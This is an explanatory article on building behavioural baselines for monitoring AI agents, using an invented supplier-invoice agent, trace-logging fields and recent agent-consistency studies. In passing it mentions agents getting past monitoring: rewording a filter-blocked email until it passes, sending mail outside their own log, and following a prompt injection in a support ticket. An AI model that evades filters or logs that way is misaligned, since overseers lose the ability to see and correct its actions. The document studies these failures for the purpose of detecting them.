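# Behavioural baselines for monitoring AI agents: written specifications and learned profiles

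## Agents, traces and the idea of normal behaviour

A behavioural baseline is a description of how a system normally behaves, which a monitor compares with what the system is doing now. Computer security has used baselines since the 1980s to find intruders and employees who misuse their access. The same idea now applies to AI agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over several steps with tools such as a database, an email account or a payment system. People can write the baseline as rules (a written baseline), or software can infer it from logs of past runs (a learned baseline). The two fail on different cases, so anyone who monitors an agent must decide which to use, or how to use both.

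### How an agent works and what it leaves behind

An ordinary chatbot answers one message and waits for the next, while an agent keeps working. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (2026), a study of production traffic in Microsoft 365, defines a workload as agentic when one user request can start an extended loop of model calls and tool calls with no human input in between. The study treats agency as a matter of degree.

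Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, describes the usual agent loop. The model receives a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the user's task. It replies with a structured request naming a tool and its arguments. The surrounding software runs the tool, and the model then either requests another tool or writes its final answer. Yagubyan stopped the loop after ten rounds.

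One such request is a tool call. A run is one pass through the whole loop, from request to finish, and a trace is the ordered record of a run. Yagubyan defines the trace as a sequence $\tau = (c_1, c_2, \ldots, c_k)$, in which each call $c_i$ pairs the tool's name with its arguments, followed by the final text response. For monitoring, the trace should also include what each tool returned and the context of the task, because whether a call is right can depend on earlier results.

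Take an invented agent that pays a company's supplier invoices. It has six tools: read invoice (R), look up supplier (L), match order (M), which compares the invoice with the company's purchase order, request approval (A), pay (P) and email supplier (E). Company policy requires approval for payments over $5,000. The log holds 200 runs:

| Order of tool calls | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| R-L-M-P | 150 | 75% |
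| R-L-M-A-P | 36 | 18% |
| R-L-E | 8 | 4% |
| Six other orders, each seen once | 6 | 3% |

In eight runs the agent wrote to the supplier and paid nothing, as it might when an invoice has no order number. The table's letters identify only the tools, not their arguments, which include the amount and the payee.

### Anomalies, violations and known bad patterns

"Normal" can mean what the agent usually does or what it is allowed to do, and these can easily differ. An anomaly is behaviour that differs from what the baseline describes as normal, whether or not it is harmful. A violation is behaviour that breaks a stated rule.

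Suppose the agent pays a $7,000 invoice in the order R-L-M-P without the approval it needs, which is a violation. A baseline that covers only the order of calls would not flag the run, because three quarters of the runs in the log have the same order. Conversely, each of the six one-off runs is an anomaly against a baseline made of the three common orders, though it may break no rule. For example, the agent may have repeated a supplier lookup that timed out.

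A monitor can also work without any description of normal behaviour. *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues, 1996) distinguishes misuse detection, which searches for the known patterns of past intrusions, from anomaly detection, which assumes only that an intrusion will make the system behave differently. Behaviour that matches neither a known intrusion nor the description of normal behaviour will get past a misuse detector, but an anomaly detector will flag it. For the invoice agent, a misuse detector might hold the pattern of one known fraud, an email asking the company to change a supplier's bank details. It would catch that fraud and identify it for the clerk, but it would miss a new kind of fraud.

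A baseline, whether written by people or learned by software, describes acceptable behaviour, so it belongs on the anomaly side of this division. However, a written rule that forbids one specific thing, such as paying the same invoice twice, works much like a misuse pattern.

### False alarm rate, recall and precision

Forrest and colleagues note that every baseline involves a trade-off, because defining normal too narrowly produces false alarms and defining it too broadly lets unacceptable behaviour through. Three ratios measure how well a monitor performs.

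- The false alarm rate is the share of legitimate runs that the monitor flags.
- Recall is the share of bad runs that it flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged runs that are in fact bad.

If all 200 logged runs are legitimate, a monitor that accepts only the three common orders flags 6 of them, a false alarm rate of 3%. Even at this rate, most alarms can be false when bad runs are rare. Suppose a later batch contains 1,000 legitimate runs and 10 bad ones, and the monitor flags 30 of the legitimate runs (still 3%) and 8 of the bad ones. Recall is 80%, but only 8 of the 38 flagged runs are bad, so precision is about 21%, and a clerk who checks the alarms will find nothing wrong in roughly four out of five.

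Precision is low because bad runs are rare. If the batch had 100 bad runs instead of 10, the same monitor's precision would be 80/110, about 73%. A buyer or builder can therefore infer very little from the false alarm rate alone about how much of the clerk's time the monitor will waste.

### Origins in intrusion detection

Both kinds of baseline are decades older than language models. Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) started from the hypothesis that a break-in shows up as abnormal use of the computer. It proposed building statistical profiles of normal activity from audit records, the system's log of who did what. According to Forrest and colleagues, the profiles in the systems that followed changed gradually with a user's habits, and an abrupt change counted as a sign of intrusion.

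In the 1990s two groups turned from monitoring people to monitoring programs. They chose privileged Unix programs, which can do great damage because they run with the system administrator's powers. In *Specification-based Detection for Unix Privileged Programs*, Ko (1995) objected that misuse detection requires knowing a program's weaknesses in advance, and these are often subtle and very hard to find. Ko instead proposed specifying each program's desirable behaviour, based on its function and the system's security policy, and having a monitor report anything outside that specification. Ko reported that a prototype detected several known attacks instantaneously. Ko, Manfred Ruschitzka and Karl Levitt published a version for distributed systems in 1997.

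Forrest and colleagues wanted to avoid writing specifications. They recorded normal runs of sendmail, a Unix mail program, and built a database of which system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) followed which within a short window. They created 112 messages to cover as many normal variations as possible. These messages generated over 1.5 million system calls, but with a window of six calls the database had only about 1,500 entries, and almost nothing new appeared after roughly the first 3,000 calls. They then traced four successful attacks, three on sendmail and one on the printing program lpr, which had its own database. With the same window size, between 0.3% and 4.2% of the sequences in these traces were absent from the relevant database.

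The experiment showed that a very simple description of normal behaviour could separate some attacks from ordinary operation, but it did not measure a false alarm rate. Normal sendmail scored zero mismatches, but Forrest and colleagues had added mismatches to the database as they occurred, so sendmail was tested against a record of the same behaviour. The messages were also artificial, and they listed a test on a regularly used mail server as future work.

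They also left out the parameters of each system call, which the hand-written specifications covered. This saved a lot of work, but the same omission lets the unapproved $7,000 payment through. They expected to miss other things, such as an intruder using someone else's account, and suggested that profiles of users might catch those.

They argued that the method worked because the code of most programs is static and the system calls sit at fixed places within it, so short stretches of behaviour repeat even when whole runs differ. For the same reason, they preferred to monitor programs rather than people, whose habits change. An agent is software, but its tool calls do not sit at fixed places in any code, because the model chooses the next one each time.

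### Why profiles of people fit agents badly

Most companies that profile behaviour today profile their employees. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, an opinion piece by a security officer at the vendor Exabeam, argues that these profiles depend on predictable hours, familiar locations and a consistent set of applications. An employee's login at 3 am may be worth checking, but an agent may legitimately work around the clock and contact dozens of services within seconds as part of one task. Exabeam has an obvious interest in concluding that companies need new baselines, but measurements of agent traffic mostly support the argument.

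The idea of normal behaviour has the least support when it is applied to agents' working hours. In the production data of *Semantics, Workflows, and Infrastructure* (2026), automated activation started 35.8% of tasks, and this activity was spread fairly evenly through the day. Users started the other 64.2%, and those tasks followed the rhythm of the workday. The time of day can therefore be interpreted only if the trigger is known. It may be useful for monitoring an agent that employees start by hand, but much less useful for one that starts whenever an invoice arrives.

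Agents make calls much faster than people do. *Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (2026), which compares agents with human users on computing clusters, reports a median of 3.53 calls a minute for agents and 0.17 for people, a ratio of about 21. Agents also skip the pauses people need to read and think. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) cites traces in which the median gap between an agent's requests is near zero, compared with 2 to 5 seconds in interactive human use. A speed threshold based on employees' activity would therefore flag almost every agent run.

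Raising the limit only partly helps, because agents' activity can be very uneven. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 545,833 intervals between posts by the 100 most active agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. About a quarter of the intervals were shorter than one second, and long idle periods separated the bursts. The paper tested whether posts arrived independently at a constant average rate, which is a natural assumption if an agent reacts to each item separately, and found clear evidence that they did not. Posting on a social network is different from paying invoices, but a monitor that uses only an agent's average rate could still flag ordinary bursts like these as an attack.

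Agents also vary in the steps they choose. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran agents built on four models ten times on each of 200 questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The agents had only three tools (search, retrieve and finish). With identical input and no attacker involved, they still produced between 2.3 and 4.2 distinct sequences of actions per ten runs, depending on the model.

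Yagubyan's results are more encouraging for building a baseline. Six models attempted 19 office-type tasks ten times each, producing 1,140 traces. To compare two runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. For example, R-L-M-P and R-L-M-A-P differ by one insertion, and the longer sequence has five calls, so their similarity is 0.8. The average similarity was 0.87. The tools' arguments varied more, with an average overlap of 0.69, and vague requests lowered both figures. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so live systems would probably show more variation. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well differ.

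In both studies, more varied behaviour was associated with more wrong answers. Mehta found 82–87% accuracy on questions where an agent used at most two distinct sequences, and 41–65% where it used four or more, though much of the gap reflects harder questions. This is some reason to monitor for unusual sequences even when nobody is attacking. But usual sequences can also lead to wrong answers. Of the errors that Mehta recorded for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61% were on questions where its behaviour was consistent. If an agent makes the same mistake every time, a baseline learned from its log would include that mistake as normal behaviour.

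Yagubyan also found that differences in arguments did not predict failure. Many were trivial, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in another. This finding should not carry over to the invoice agent, whose arguments include the payee and the amount. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could compare only the first two tool calls with a reference trace, because 60% of divergences between runs begin there. This should not carry over either, because all 194 runs in the invoice agent's three common orders begin with R-L, and any payment comes last.

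## What the baseline must specify

Before writing a rule or training a profile, anyone who builds a baseline for the invoice agent must choose whose behaviour it describes and which aspects of that behaviour it covers. More rules or data will not make up for a poor choice. A baseline that records only the order of tool calls would miss a payment to the wrong account, even if it were built from a million runs.

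### Agent, class, task type or user

The company could keep a baseline for the invoice agent, for a class of similar agents, for each type of task, or for each user the agent serves. The choice determines which past runs a monitor compares with a new one.

Assume again that all 200 runs in the log are legitimate. Every run in the order R-L-M-P must then have been for $5,000 or less, because larger payments need approval. A single baseline for the whole agent would not flag an unapproved $7,000 payment made in that order, because the order is normal for smaller invoices. A separate baseline for invoices over $5,000 would flag it, because the order never occurs in those runs.

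But narrower baselines rest on less evidence. Suppose the eight R-L-E runs are the only ones in which the invoice had no order number. If 10% of legitimate runs of this type took another route, there would still be a 43% chance ($0.9^8$) of seeing none of them in eight runs. The monitor would then raise a false alarm the first time one occurred.

A baseline for a class of agents draws on more data than a baseline for one agent, but it is less specific. If five subsidiaries each run a similar invoice agent, their combined log is about five times as long as one agent's, and a sixth agent has a baseline on its first day. But behaviour that is normal for one agent then counts as normal for all of them. If only one subsidiary buys from abroad, a foreign payment by another subsidiary's agent will raise no alarm.

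Baselines for individual users can reveal that a clerk who normally handles office supplies has started submitting invoices for building work. But they also leave less data for each baseline. With 20 clerks, the 200 runs average ten per clerk.

The company can use different units for different parts of the baseline. For the invoice agent, it makes sense to keep one list of permitted tools for the whole agent, an expected order of calls for each type of task, and a usual amount for each supplier. That way, only the parts that need a narrow baseline require the extra data to build one.

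### Seven layers of behaviour

A baseline can describe one aspect of behaviour in detail and omit another. The table divides behaviour into seven layers and gives an entry for the invoice agent in each. Each failure in the last column leaves the other six layers looking normal.

| Layer | Entry for the invoice agent | Failure that only this layer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and authority | Uses its own account; an incoming invoice or an accounts clerk starts the run | A sales employee starts a run for an ordinary invoice |
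| Permitted tools | R, L, M, A, P and E | Someone gives the agent a seventh tool, which edits supplier records, and it has not used it yet |
| Order of calls | Match before payment; above $5,000, approval before payment too | The agent pays $7,000 and requests approval afterwards |
| Arguments | Pays the matched amount to the account in the supplier's record | The agent pays the right amount to an account printed on the invoice |
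| Data touched | Reads only the records of the supplier on the invoice | The usual lookup returns every supplier's bank details |
| Volume and timing | One payment per run; rarely two to the same supplier in a day | A supplier splits a $7,000 bill into two invoices, and the agent pays $3,500 twice within an hour |
| Contact with other agents | Takes invoices from a mail-sorting agent; a separate purchasing agent writes the orders | The purchasing agent writes an order to fit a false invoice, and the invoice agent matches and pays it |

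Arguments and data need separate entries because a call's arguments show only what the agent asked for. In the lookup failure, the request is the usual one and only the result shows the problem. A monitor can find the split bill only by counting across runs.

Contact between agents is harder still, because a monitor may have to examine several agents' traces together. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) gives the example of a bank that must keep its advisory and trading sides apart. An advisory agent reads confidential data about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. The trading agent's reply may contain related information, which the advisory agent now holds alongside the confidential data. Neither agent has broken a rule by itself, and checking each against its own baseline would reveal nothing wrong.

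### Why the same call can be normal or abnormal

Few tool calls are normal or abnormal in themselves. When an invoice has no order number, the invoice agent is right to email the supplier. If the invoice has already matched an order, the email is odd, though probably harmless. If the agent has just read another supplier's bank details, the same email could leak those details. Kaptein and colleagues illustrate the general point with a database read followed by an external email, where each step is innocuous and only the sequence suggests that data is leaving the company.

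Earlier steps also matter because their results influence what the agent does next. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes a scenario in which a customer service agent opens a support ticket containing hidden instructions (a prompt injection attack), follows them and discloses account data. Opening tickets and answering queries are part of the agent's job, so a list of its normal actions would include everything it did.

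For this reason, many entries in a baseline should be conditions rather than lists. A list of accounts that the invoice agent may pay would be out of date with every new supplier. A better entry would require the agent to pay the account that the lookup returned earlier in the same run. This condition works for suppliers that have never appeared in the log, and it catches the payment to an account printed on the invoice.

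### A policy as a function of the path

Kaptein and colleagues express this dependence as a function. Each policy $j$ takes four inputs and returns a number between 0 and 1:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \in [0, 1]$$

- $A$ is the agent's identity, together with registered facts such as its purpose, owner and risk class.
- $P_i = (s_1, \ldots, s_i)$ is the path so far. Each step records the type of action, its input and its output.
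- $s^*$ is the action that the agent proposes to take next. It has a type and an input but no output, because it has not run yet.
- $\Sigma$ is the organisation's shared state: facts that no single agent's path contains, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

The function returns the probability that carrying out $s^*$ would violate policy $j$. Kaptein and colleagues require the function to be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same result) so that an auditor can later reproduce each decision.

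Suppose the invoice agent has read a $7,000 invoice, looked up the supplier and matched the order, and now proposes to pay. The approval policy returns 1 because the path contains no approval. If the agent obtains approval before proposing the same payment, the policy returns 0. Suppose instead that two invoice agents share an inbox and one has already paid this invoice. Nothing in the other agent's path is wrong, so only $\Sigma$ can show that it is about to pay the invoice again.

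Ordinary access control is a special case of the function that uses only $A$ and the type of $s^*$. It returns 0 if the agent may use that tool and 1 if it may not, so it covers the permitted tools and little else in the table. An instruction in the system prompt to seek approval makes an unapproved payment less likely, but it is not a policy in this sense because it does not check whether such a payment is about to happen.

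The identity $A$ needs more than a name. Kaptein and colleagues propose storing a cryptographic hash (a digital fingerprint) of the agent's definition and comparing it with the running version at the start of each task. This check would reveal the seventh tool before the agent could use it. The definition should also include the model, because a new model can change behaviour in most of the other layers.

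A monitor can update a few values at each step, such as the number of steps, the most sensitive data read so far and whether a human has given approval, rather than reread the whole path. Kaptein and colleagues argue that such a summary is enough for all their example policies.

However, a summary can easily keep too little. Their example approval policy checks only whether an approval step appears somewhere in the path. An invoice agent that obtained approval for $5,200 and then paid $7,000 would satisfy it. For this agent, the summary must include the invoice and the amount that the manager approved.

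To combine the policies, Kaptein and colleagues compute the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j \bigl(1 - \pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma)\bigr)$$

If 20 policies each return 0.05, the combined score is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would block. The formula also treats the policies as independent, but often they will not be. For example, if an unfamiliar payee raises the scores of two policies, the same fact is counted twice.

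The scores are a weaker point. Treating 0.7 as a 70% chance of a violation requires many past runs labelled as violations or non-violations, and Kaptein and colleagues say that such data does not yet exist at the necessary scale. Kyvvu's policy engine, which the paper describes, treats the scores as measures of severity rather than as probabilities. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors list an affiliation with Kyvvu.

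This matters less than it may seem because most of the rules organisations need are binary, according to Kaptein and colleagues. When every policy returns 0 or 1, the combined score is 1 if any policy returns 1, and nobody has to estimate a probability. The four inputs are still a useful checklist of what a baseline may need. A learned profile could take the same inputs and return how unusual an action is instead of how likely it is to break a rule.

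### Which behaviour is stable enough to specify

A baseline entry is useful only if legitimate runs mostly match it. Yagubyan reports average similarities of 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69 for their arguments. This suggests that order is easier to specify, but the figures depend on how each similarity is measured.

To compare the order of tool calls in two runs, Yagubyan uses edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other. Yagubyan then converts the distance to a similarity score and averages it over all pairs of runs of a task, so ten runs give 45 pairs.

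The measure for arguments compares the first call of one run with the first call of the other, the second with the second, and so on. At each step that both runs reach, it takes the argument values that the two calls have in common and divides their number by the number of distinct values in either call. It then averages over all the steps and pairs. Here are two runs of the invoice agent on the same $1,200 invoice:

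| Call | Run 1 | Run 2 | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | file: 1042.pdf | file: 1042.pdf | 1/1 |
| L | name: Brandt Ltd | name: brandt ltd | 0/2 |
| M | invoice: 1042; order: 77 | invoice: 1042; order: 77 | 2/2 |
| P | account: 310; amount: 1,200; note: Invoice 1042 | account: 310; amount: 1,200; note: Inv. 1042 | 2/4 |

Both runs use the tools in the same order, so the order similarity is 1. The argument consistency is $(1 + 0 + 1 + 0.5)/4$, or about 0.63, although both runs did the same thing.

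Matching calls by position creates another problem, which Yagubyan lists as a limitation. If one run is R-L-M-P and the other is R-L-M-A-P, the payment in the first run is compared with the request for approval in the second, and the two payments are never compared. A monitor that compares arguments should match each payment with the payment in the other run.

Yagubyan tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Order similarity ranged from 0.71 for Llama to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. Argument consistency ranged from 0.57 to 0.81, but these differences were not statistically significant.

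The wording of the task affected arguments more than order. Argument consistency was 0.52 on ambiguous tasks, such as "Get me ready for the investor call", and 0.72 on the others. Order similarity was 0.79 on ambiguous tasks and 0.89 on the others. There were only four ambiguous tasks, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the difference supports keeping separate baselines for different types of task. Paying an invoice is a narrow task, but if clerks could also ask the agent to "sort out this supplier's account", those runs would need their own baseline and would probably fit it less well.

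Mehta also found that the number of distinct action sequences in ten runs on the same input varied by model, averaging 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2.4 for GPT-5, 3.2 for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. These runs used a temperature of 0.7 (temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words). In a smaller test with 20 questions and five runs each, Mehta set the temperature to zero. Claude and Gemini then repeated the same sequence every time, while GPT-5 still averaged 1.4 sequences and Llama 2.3. Lowering the temperature can therefore make an agent easier to describe, but it does not guarantee that every run will be the same.

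The number of steps varied much more between models. On 50 programming tasks in which the agents could run any shell command, GPT-5 averaged 10.5 steps and Gemini 81.8. A limit of 40 steps per run would be generous for GPT-5 but would flag most of Gemini's runs.

All of these models have successors, but newer models do not necessarily behave more consistently. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks. The latest models were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can solve a task in more ways.

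Rabanser and colleagues also measured how often each type of action occurred, regardless of order. Agents repeated this mix of actions much more reliably than the order, which the study measured with the same edit distance as Yagubyan. The two results are compatible, since order seems to be steadier than arguments, and the mix steadier than order. The agents' token use and computing time varied widely, especially on the general-assistant tasks. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, predicts that agents that keep to the same mix and order will use similar resources. If that is right, volume should be fairly easy to specify for an agent as narrow as the invoice agent.

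The mix of calls is the most stable thing to specify, but it cannot distinguish R-L-M-A-P from R-L-M-P-A, in which the agent pays before it has approval. It is better to specify only the parts of the order that matter. The baseline can require a match before every payment and approval before every payment over $5,000, and leave the agent free to repeat a lookup or read the invoice twice.

The level of detail in a baseline also affects how stable an agent's behaviour looks. In *DistDebug-Bench*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents 120 real bugs to diagnose in large distributed systems. For three models (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2-Codex), they compared the first five shell commands across three attempts at each bug. The commands differed on all 120 bugs for every model, but the first source file the agent searched or read differed on only 27 to 32 bugs, depending on the model.

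Jiang and colleagues point out that trivial differences, such as an extra option, were enough to make commands count as different. Almost every new run would therefore have looked abnormal against a baseline of exact commands, while a baseline of the files the agent opened would have been more stable. For an agent with a shell, the file is usually also closer to the information a monitor needs.

Results for the newest models mostly concern outcomes. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) tests agents on software tasks in unfamiliar code. The standard deviation of scores between runs of the same task averaged 7.3 points for GPT-6 Astra, 13.6 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 16.9 for Claude Fable 5.1, so even among the strongest models, some vary about twice as much as others. The scores do not show how much the agents' steps varied, because two runs can get the same score through different steps.

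### Harmless and harmful differences in arguments

Most variation in arguments is harmless, but many of the worst things an agent can do differ from its normal work only in their arguments. For example, a third run on the $1,200 invoice could be identical to run 1 except that it pays account 884, which belongs to a fraudster. The first three calls overlap completely and the payment call overlaps by 2/4, so the argument consistency with run 1 is 0.875. Run 2, which was harmless, scored 0.63, so a monitor that flagged runs with low argument consistency would flag run 2 before the fraudulent run.

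This kind of error also occurred in the customer-service tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used, where agents could issue refunds and change bookings. The most common violation across all models was a wrong amount, such as a refund larger than the customer's payment. The counts are approximate because a language model judged the violations. Checking an agent's calls against a list of permitted tools or a correct order cannot reveal a wrong amount.

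The baseline therefore has to treat arguments differently according to what they do. For the payment, the account must be identical to the one in the supplier's record, and the amount and invoice number must be identical to those in the match. The supplier's name in a lookup can vary in spelling and capitalization, so the monitor should convert names to a standard form before comparing them. This would have removed the difference between "Brandt Ltd" and "brandt ltd".

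Free text is harder to specify. In Yagubyan's runs, the agents' final replies matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the tool calls were the same, and emails to suppliers would probably vary similarly. Comparing an email's text with earlier emails is therefore pointless, but ignoring it could let data leave the company undetected. The monitor can instead check for specific contents, such as a bank account number that does not belong to the recipient.

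Strict conditions on the payment also depend on the records being correct. If a fraudster has already changed the bank details in the supplier's record, a payment to the false account will match the record and meet every condition. Comparing it with earlier payments to the same supplier would show that the account is new, but the supplier might really have changed banks, so a clerk would still have to call the supplier to check.

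## What each approach needs before it can start

A company needs several things for either kind of baseline, including detailed logs. For example, to check that the invoice agent pays the account in the supplier's record, a monitor must see both account numbers. If the log contains only tool names, the monitor can't apply that rule or learn it. Beyond these shared needs, a written baseline depends mostly on people who know the work and can decide what to allow, while a learned baseline depends on a large, clean record of past runs.

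### Which agents exist and who answers for them

A company cannot build a baseline for an agent it does not know about, so it needs an inventory of its agents. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists obstacles raised in three workshops and 87 papers. One is that employees use AI services through personal accounts without their employer knowing who is using what. The report does not show how common each obstacle is.

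Each agent also needs a named owner who can explain an odd run and confirm whether a change was deliberate. For the invoice agent, this might be the head of accounts payable. Workshop participants complained that there was no clear plan for what to do after a monitor found an anomaly. Because owners change jobs, Microsoft's identity-management product, Entra, offers workflows that transfer an agent to a new sponsor when the old one moves or leaves.

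The log must then tie every action to one agent, but it often identifies a person instead. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), many systems log a call that an agent makes for a user as if the user had made it. If the invoice agent pays with a clerk's credentials, the log mixes the agent's payments with the clerk's, and a profile learned from it doesn't accurately describe either of them. The paper recommends delegated credentials, which name both the person who gave the authority and the agent that used it.

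Monitoring products can also mix an agent's activity with its user's. *Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes* (2026), a tracker that reproduces edits to Microsoft's documentation, shows that Entra attributes risky activity to the user when an agent acts with that user's permissions. Microsoft sensibly does this so that the company can deal with a compromised user without stopping the agent for everyone else. But anyone who wants a baseline for the agent has to collect those actions separately.

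Standards for agent identity are still in draft. A February draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF, 2026) requires a unique identifier for every agent and assumes that it stays the same for the lifetime of the agent's identity. The identifier may stay the same when the model or prompt changes, so the log must also record the agent's version.

### The fields of a trace

In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) distinguish between recording that an action happened and recording enough to reconstruct it. In one example, a log shows that an agent queried a database but omits the query and the data returned. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field missing from every relevant step in the log, whether the agent complied is "undecidable", however many events the log holds.

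The table lists the fields that the invoice agent's trace needs and gives a failure that could go unnoticed without each one.

| Field | Failure that could go unnoticed without it |
|---|---|
| Agent's identifier and version | Another program makes a payment through the agent's account |
| Person or event that started the run | An employee outside accounts starts a run |
| Run identifier | The agent reads one supplier's details and emails another supplier in the same run |
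| Time and order of calls | The agent pays first and requests approval afterwards |
| Tool name and arguments | The agent pays the wrong amount |
| Results | The lookup returns one account and the agent pays another |
| Approval, with approver, invoice and amount | A manager approves $5,200 and the agent pays $7,000 |
| Refused and failed calls | A filter blocks an email containing bank details, and the agent rewords it until it gets through |
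| Calling agent and its step | An agent with no right to request payments hands over an invoice |

The run identifier matters because an agent may handle several invoices at once. Without it, a lookup for one supplier followed by an email to another could be either two ordinary, overlapping runs or one run that leaks data.

For the last row, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends including three identifiers in every record of a call between agents: one for the whole workflow, one for the current task and one for the task that called it. An investigator can use the third to trace any task back to the original request. Nian and colleagues found that logs often leave out handovers between agents, retries and approvals.

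If the log omits amounts, a program that checks the $5,000 rule cannot evaluate it and can report the problem. A learned profile built from the same log will still return a score, because nothing in its data indicates that amounts matter.

A log that follows a standard may still be inadequate. API Evangelist's summary of the IETF draft lists log fields for an agent identifier, the person the agent acts for, the resource, the decision, a correlation ID (which links related records) and the risk state. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that the minimum fields in the draft's successor include the action requested but not arguments such as the recipient. A log with only those minimum fields could show that the agent made a payment, but not how much it paid or to whom.

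Recommendations differ on whether to log the model's reasoning. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers to record it, including plans that the agent rejected. *TraceAegis* (2025), which proposes an anomaly detector, uses only the inputs, outputs and order of tool calls, collected at a gateway that the calls pass through, because a company that deploys an agent may have no access to the agent's prompts or reasoning. This smaller record is a reasonable start for a baseline of actions. None of the failures in the table requires the model's reasoning to detect, though it could help a clerk understand an alarm.

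Some fields contain sensitive data, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends redacting it. But if the company deleted account numbers, the monitor could not confirm that the invoice agent paid the account from the lookup, which is the most important check on that agent. The company can instead log a keyed hash of each number, a code that is always the same for the same account but cannot be recomputed without a secret key. The monitor can then make the check without displaying the account number.

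Detailed logging need not slow an agent down much. In a test by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

### Missing entries

A log can be missing entries even when every entry in it is complete. In an invented case from Zhao and colleagues, an agent in a law-firm-style setting summarises documents and emails them. Its signed log contains three emails with attachments, but the mail gateway delivered four from the same account. The signatures are valid because they protect only the entries that exist. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the agent found a way to send mail that bypassed its log, the log lost an entry, or somebody else sent the fourth email from the agent's account.

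They prove that no check of the agent's own log can rule out such gaps. Two histories can have identical logs even if every payment had approval in one and the agent made an unlogged, unapproved payment in the other. A check that reads only the log must give the same answer in both cases, so it can never safely conclude that all payments had approval. It can still find a violation among the logged payments.

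The remedy is a record that the agent does not write. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which Dai and colleagues introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software kept about itself. A hash chain, which links each entry to the one before so that later edits show, flagged none of them. A log kept outside that software flagged all 28.

The bank statement is the obvious outside record for the invoice agent. The statement and the agent's log should show the same payments. But the statement doesn't show lookups, so the supplier database needs its own access log.

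When the records of one run are spread across different systems, which Rao and colleagues call fragmented logging, someone has to combine them. Suppose a manager approves a payment two seconds before the agent makes it, but the approval system's clock is three seconds fast. The combined trace will show the payment first, and the monitor will report a violation that never happened. The company should synchronise the clocks or have the payment system record which approval it relied on.

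Gaps in the log also need their own alert. If the approval system loses an hour of records, the missing approvals may well have been given, and Zhao and colleagues argue that reporting violations would be an error. With a learned baseline, gaps can instead cause real violations to be missed. If the log sometimes drops the order match, R-L-M-P becomes R-L-P, and the software learns to treat payment without a match as normal.

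### What a written baseline needs

A written baseline needs no history. The company can write the approval rule before the agent's first run and check that run against it.

A written specification needs a workflow that somebody can describe. An accounts clerk can explain why the company matches an invoice to an order before paying it, and what to do when an invoice has no order number. Nobody could list the acceptable steps for a task like "sort out this supplier's account", although the company could still prohibit specific actions, such as changing bank details.

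Somebody must also have the authority to decide what the description leaves open. "A manager approves payments over $5,000" does not specify whether the $5,000 includes tax, whether one approval can cover several invoices, or who approves when the manager is away. Otherwise, the engineer who writes the rule will have to make decisions that belong to the finance department.

Making a rule precise can change it considerably. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a firm claims that "a person approves every external email". The precise version covers only emails with an attachment, requires the approval to name the recipient and the file, and allows one approval to cover several documents for the same recipient. The agent could therefore satisfy the rule while sending an unapproved email without an attachment, which would make the firm's claim false. Whoever approves a written baseline should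 compare it with the claim it came from.

Finally, a program must be able to compute each condition from logged events. Nian and colleagues limit their analysis to rules of this kind, such as one that requires a user's approval before the agent may use a certain tool. Zhao and colleagues give "discloses no identifying information" as an example of a rule that a program cannot check from log fields. "Pay only genuine invoices" has the same problem, so the invoice agent's owner would have to replace it with something like "pay only invoices that match an open order", which would still allow a false invoice that matches a false order.

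The condition must also use the right evidence. In another case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's chat interface recorded that a user had confirmed an email, but the firm's policy required approval from the server that issues permissions. That server had no record of approval, so the email violated the policy. Similarly, the invoice agent's rule should check the approval system for the manager's decision rather than rely on the agent's note that the manager agreed. The approval record still cannot show that the manager read the invoice.

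Drafting the rules before setting up the log makes sense because each rule determines which fields the monitor needs. A team that starts with what the log already contains may write only the rules that are easy to check.

### How much normal behaviour the log leaves out

A learned baseline needs past runs instead of the clerk's description. A company can collect these during staging, a supervised period before full deployment, as the research system AgentGuardian does. The log must contain enough runs to cover the agent's normal behaviour, including rare but legitimate cases.

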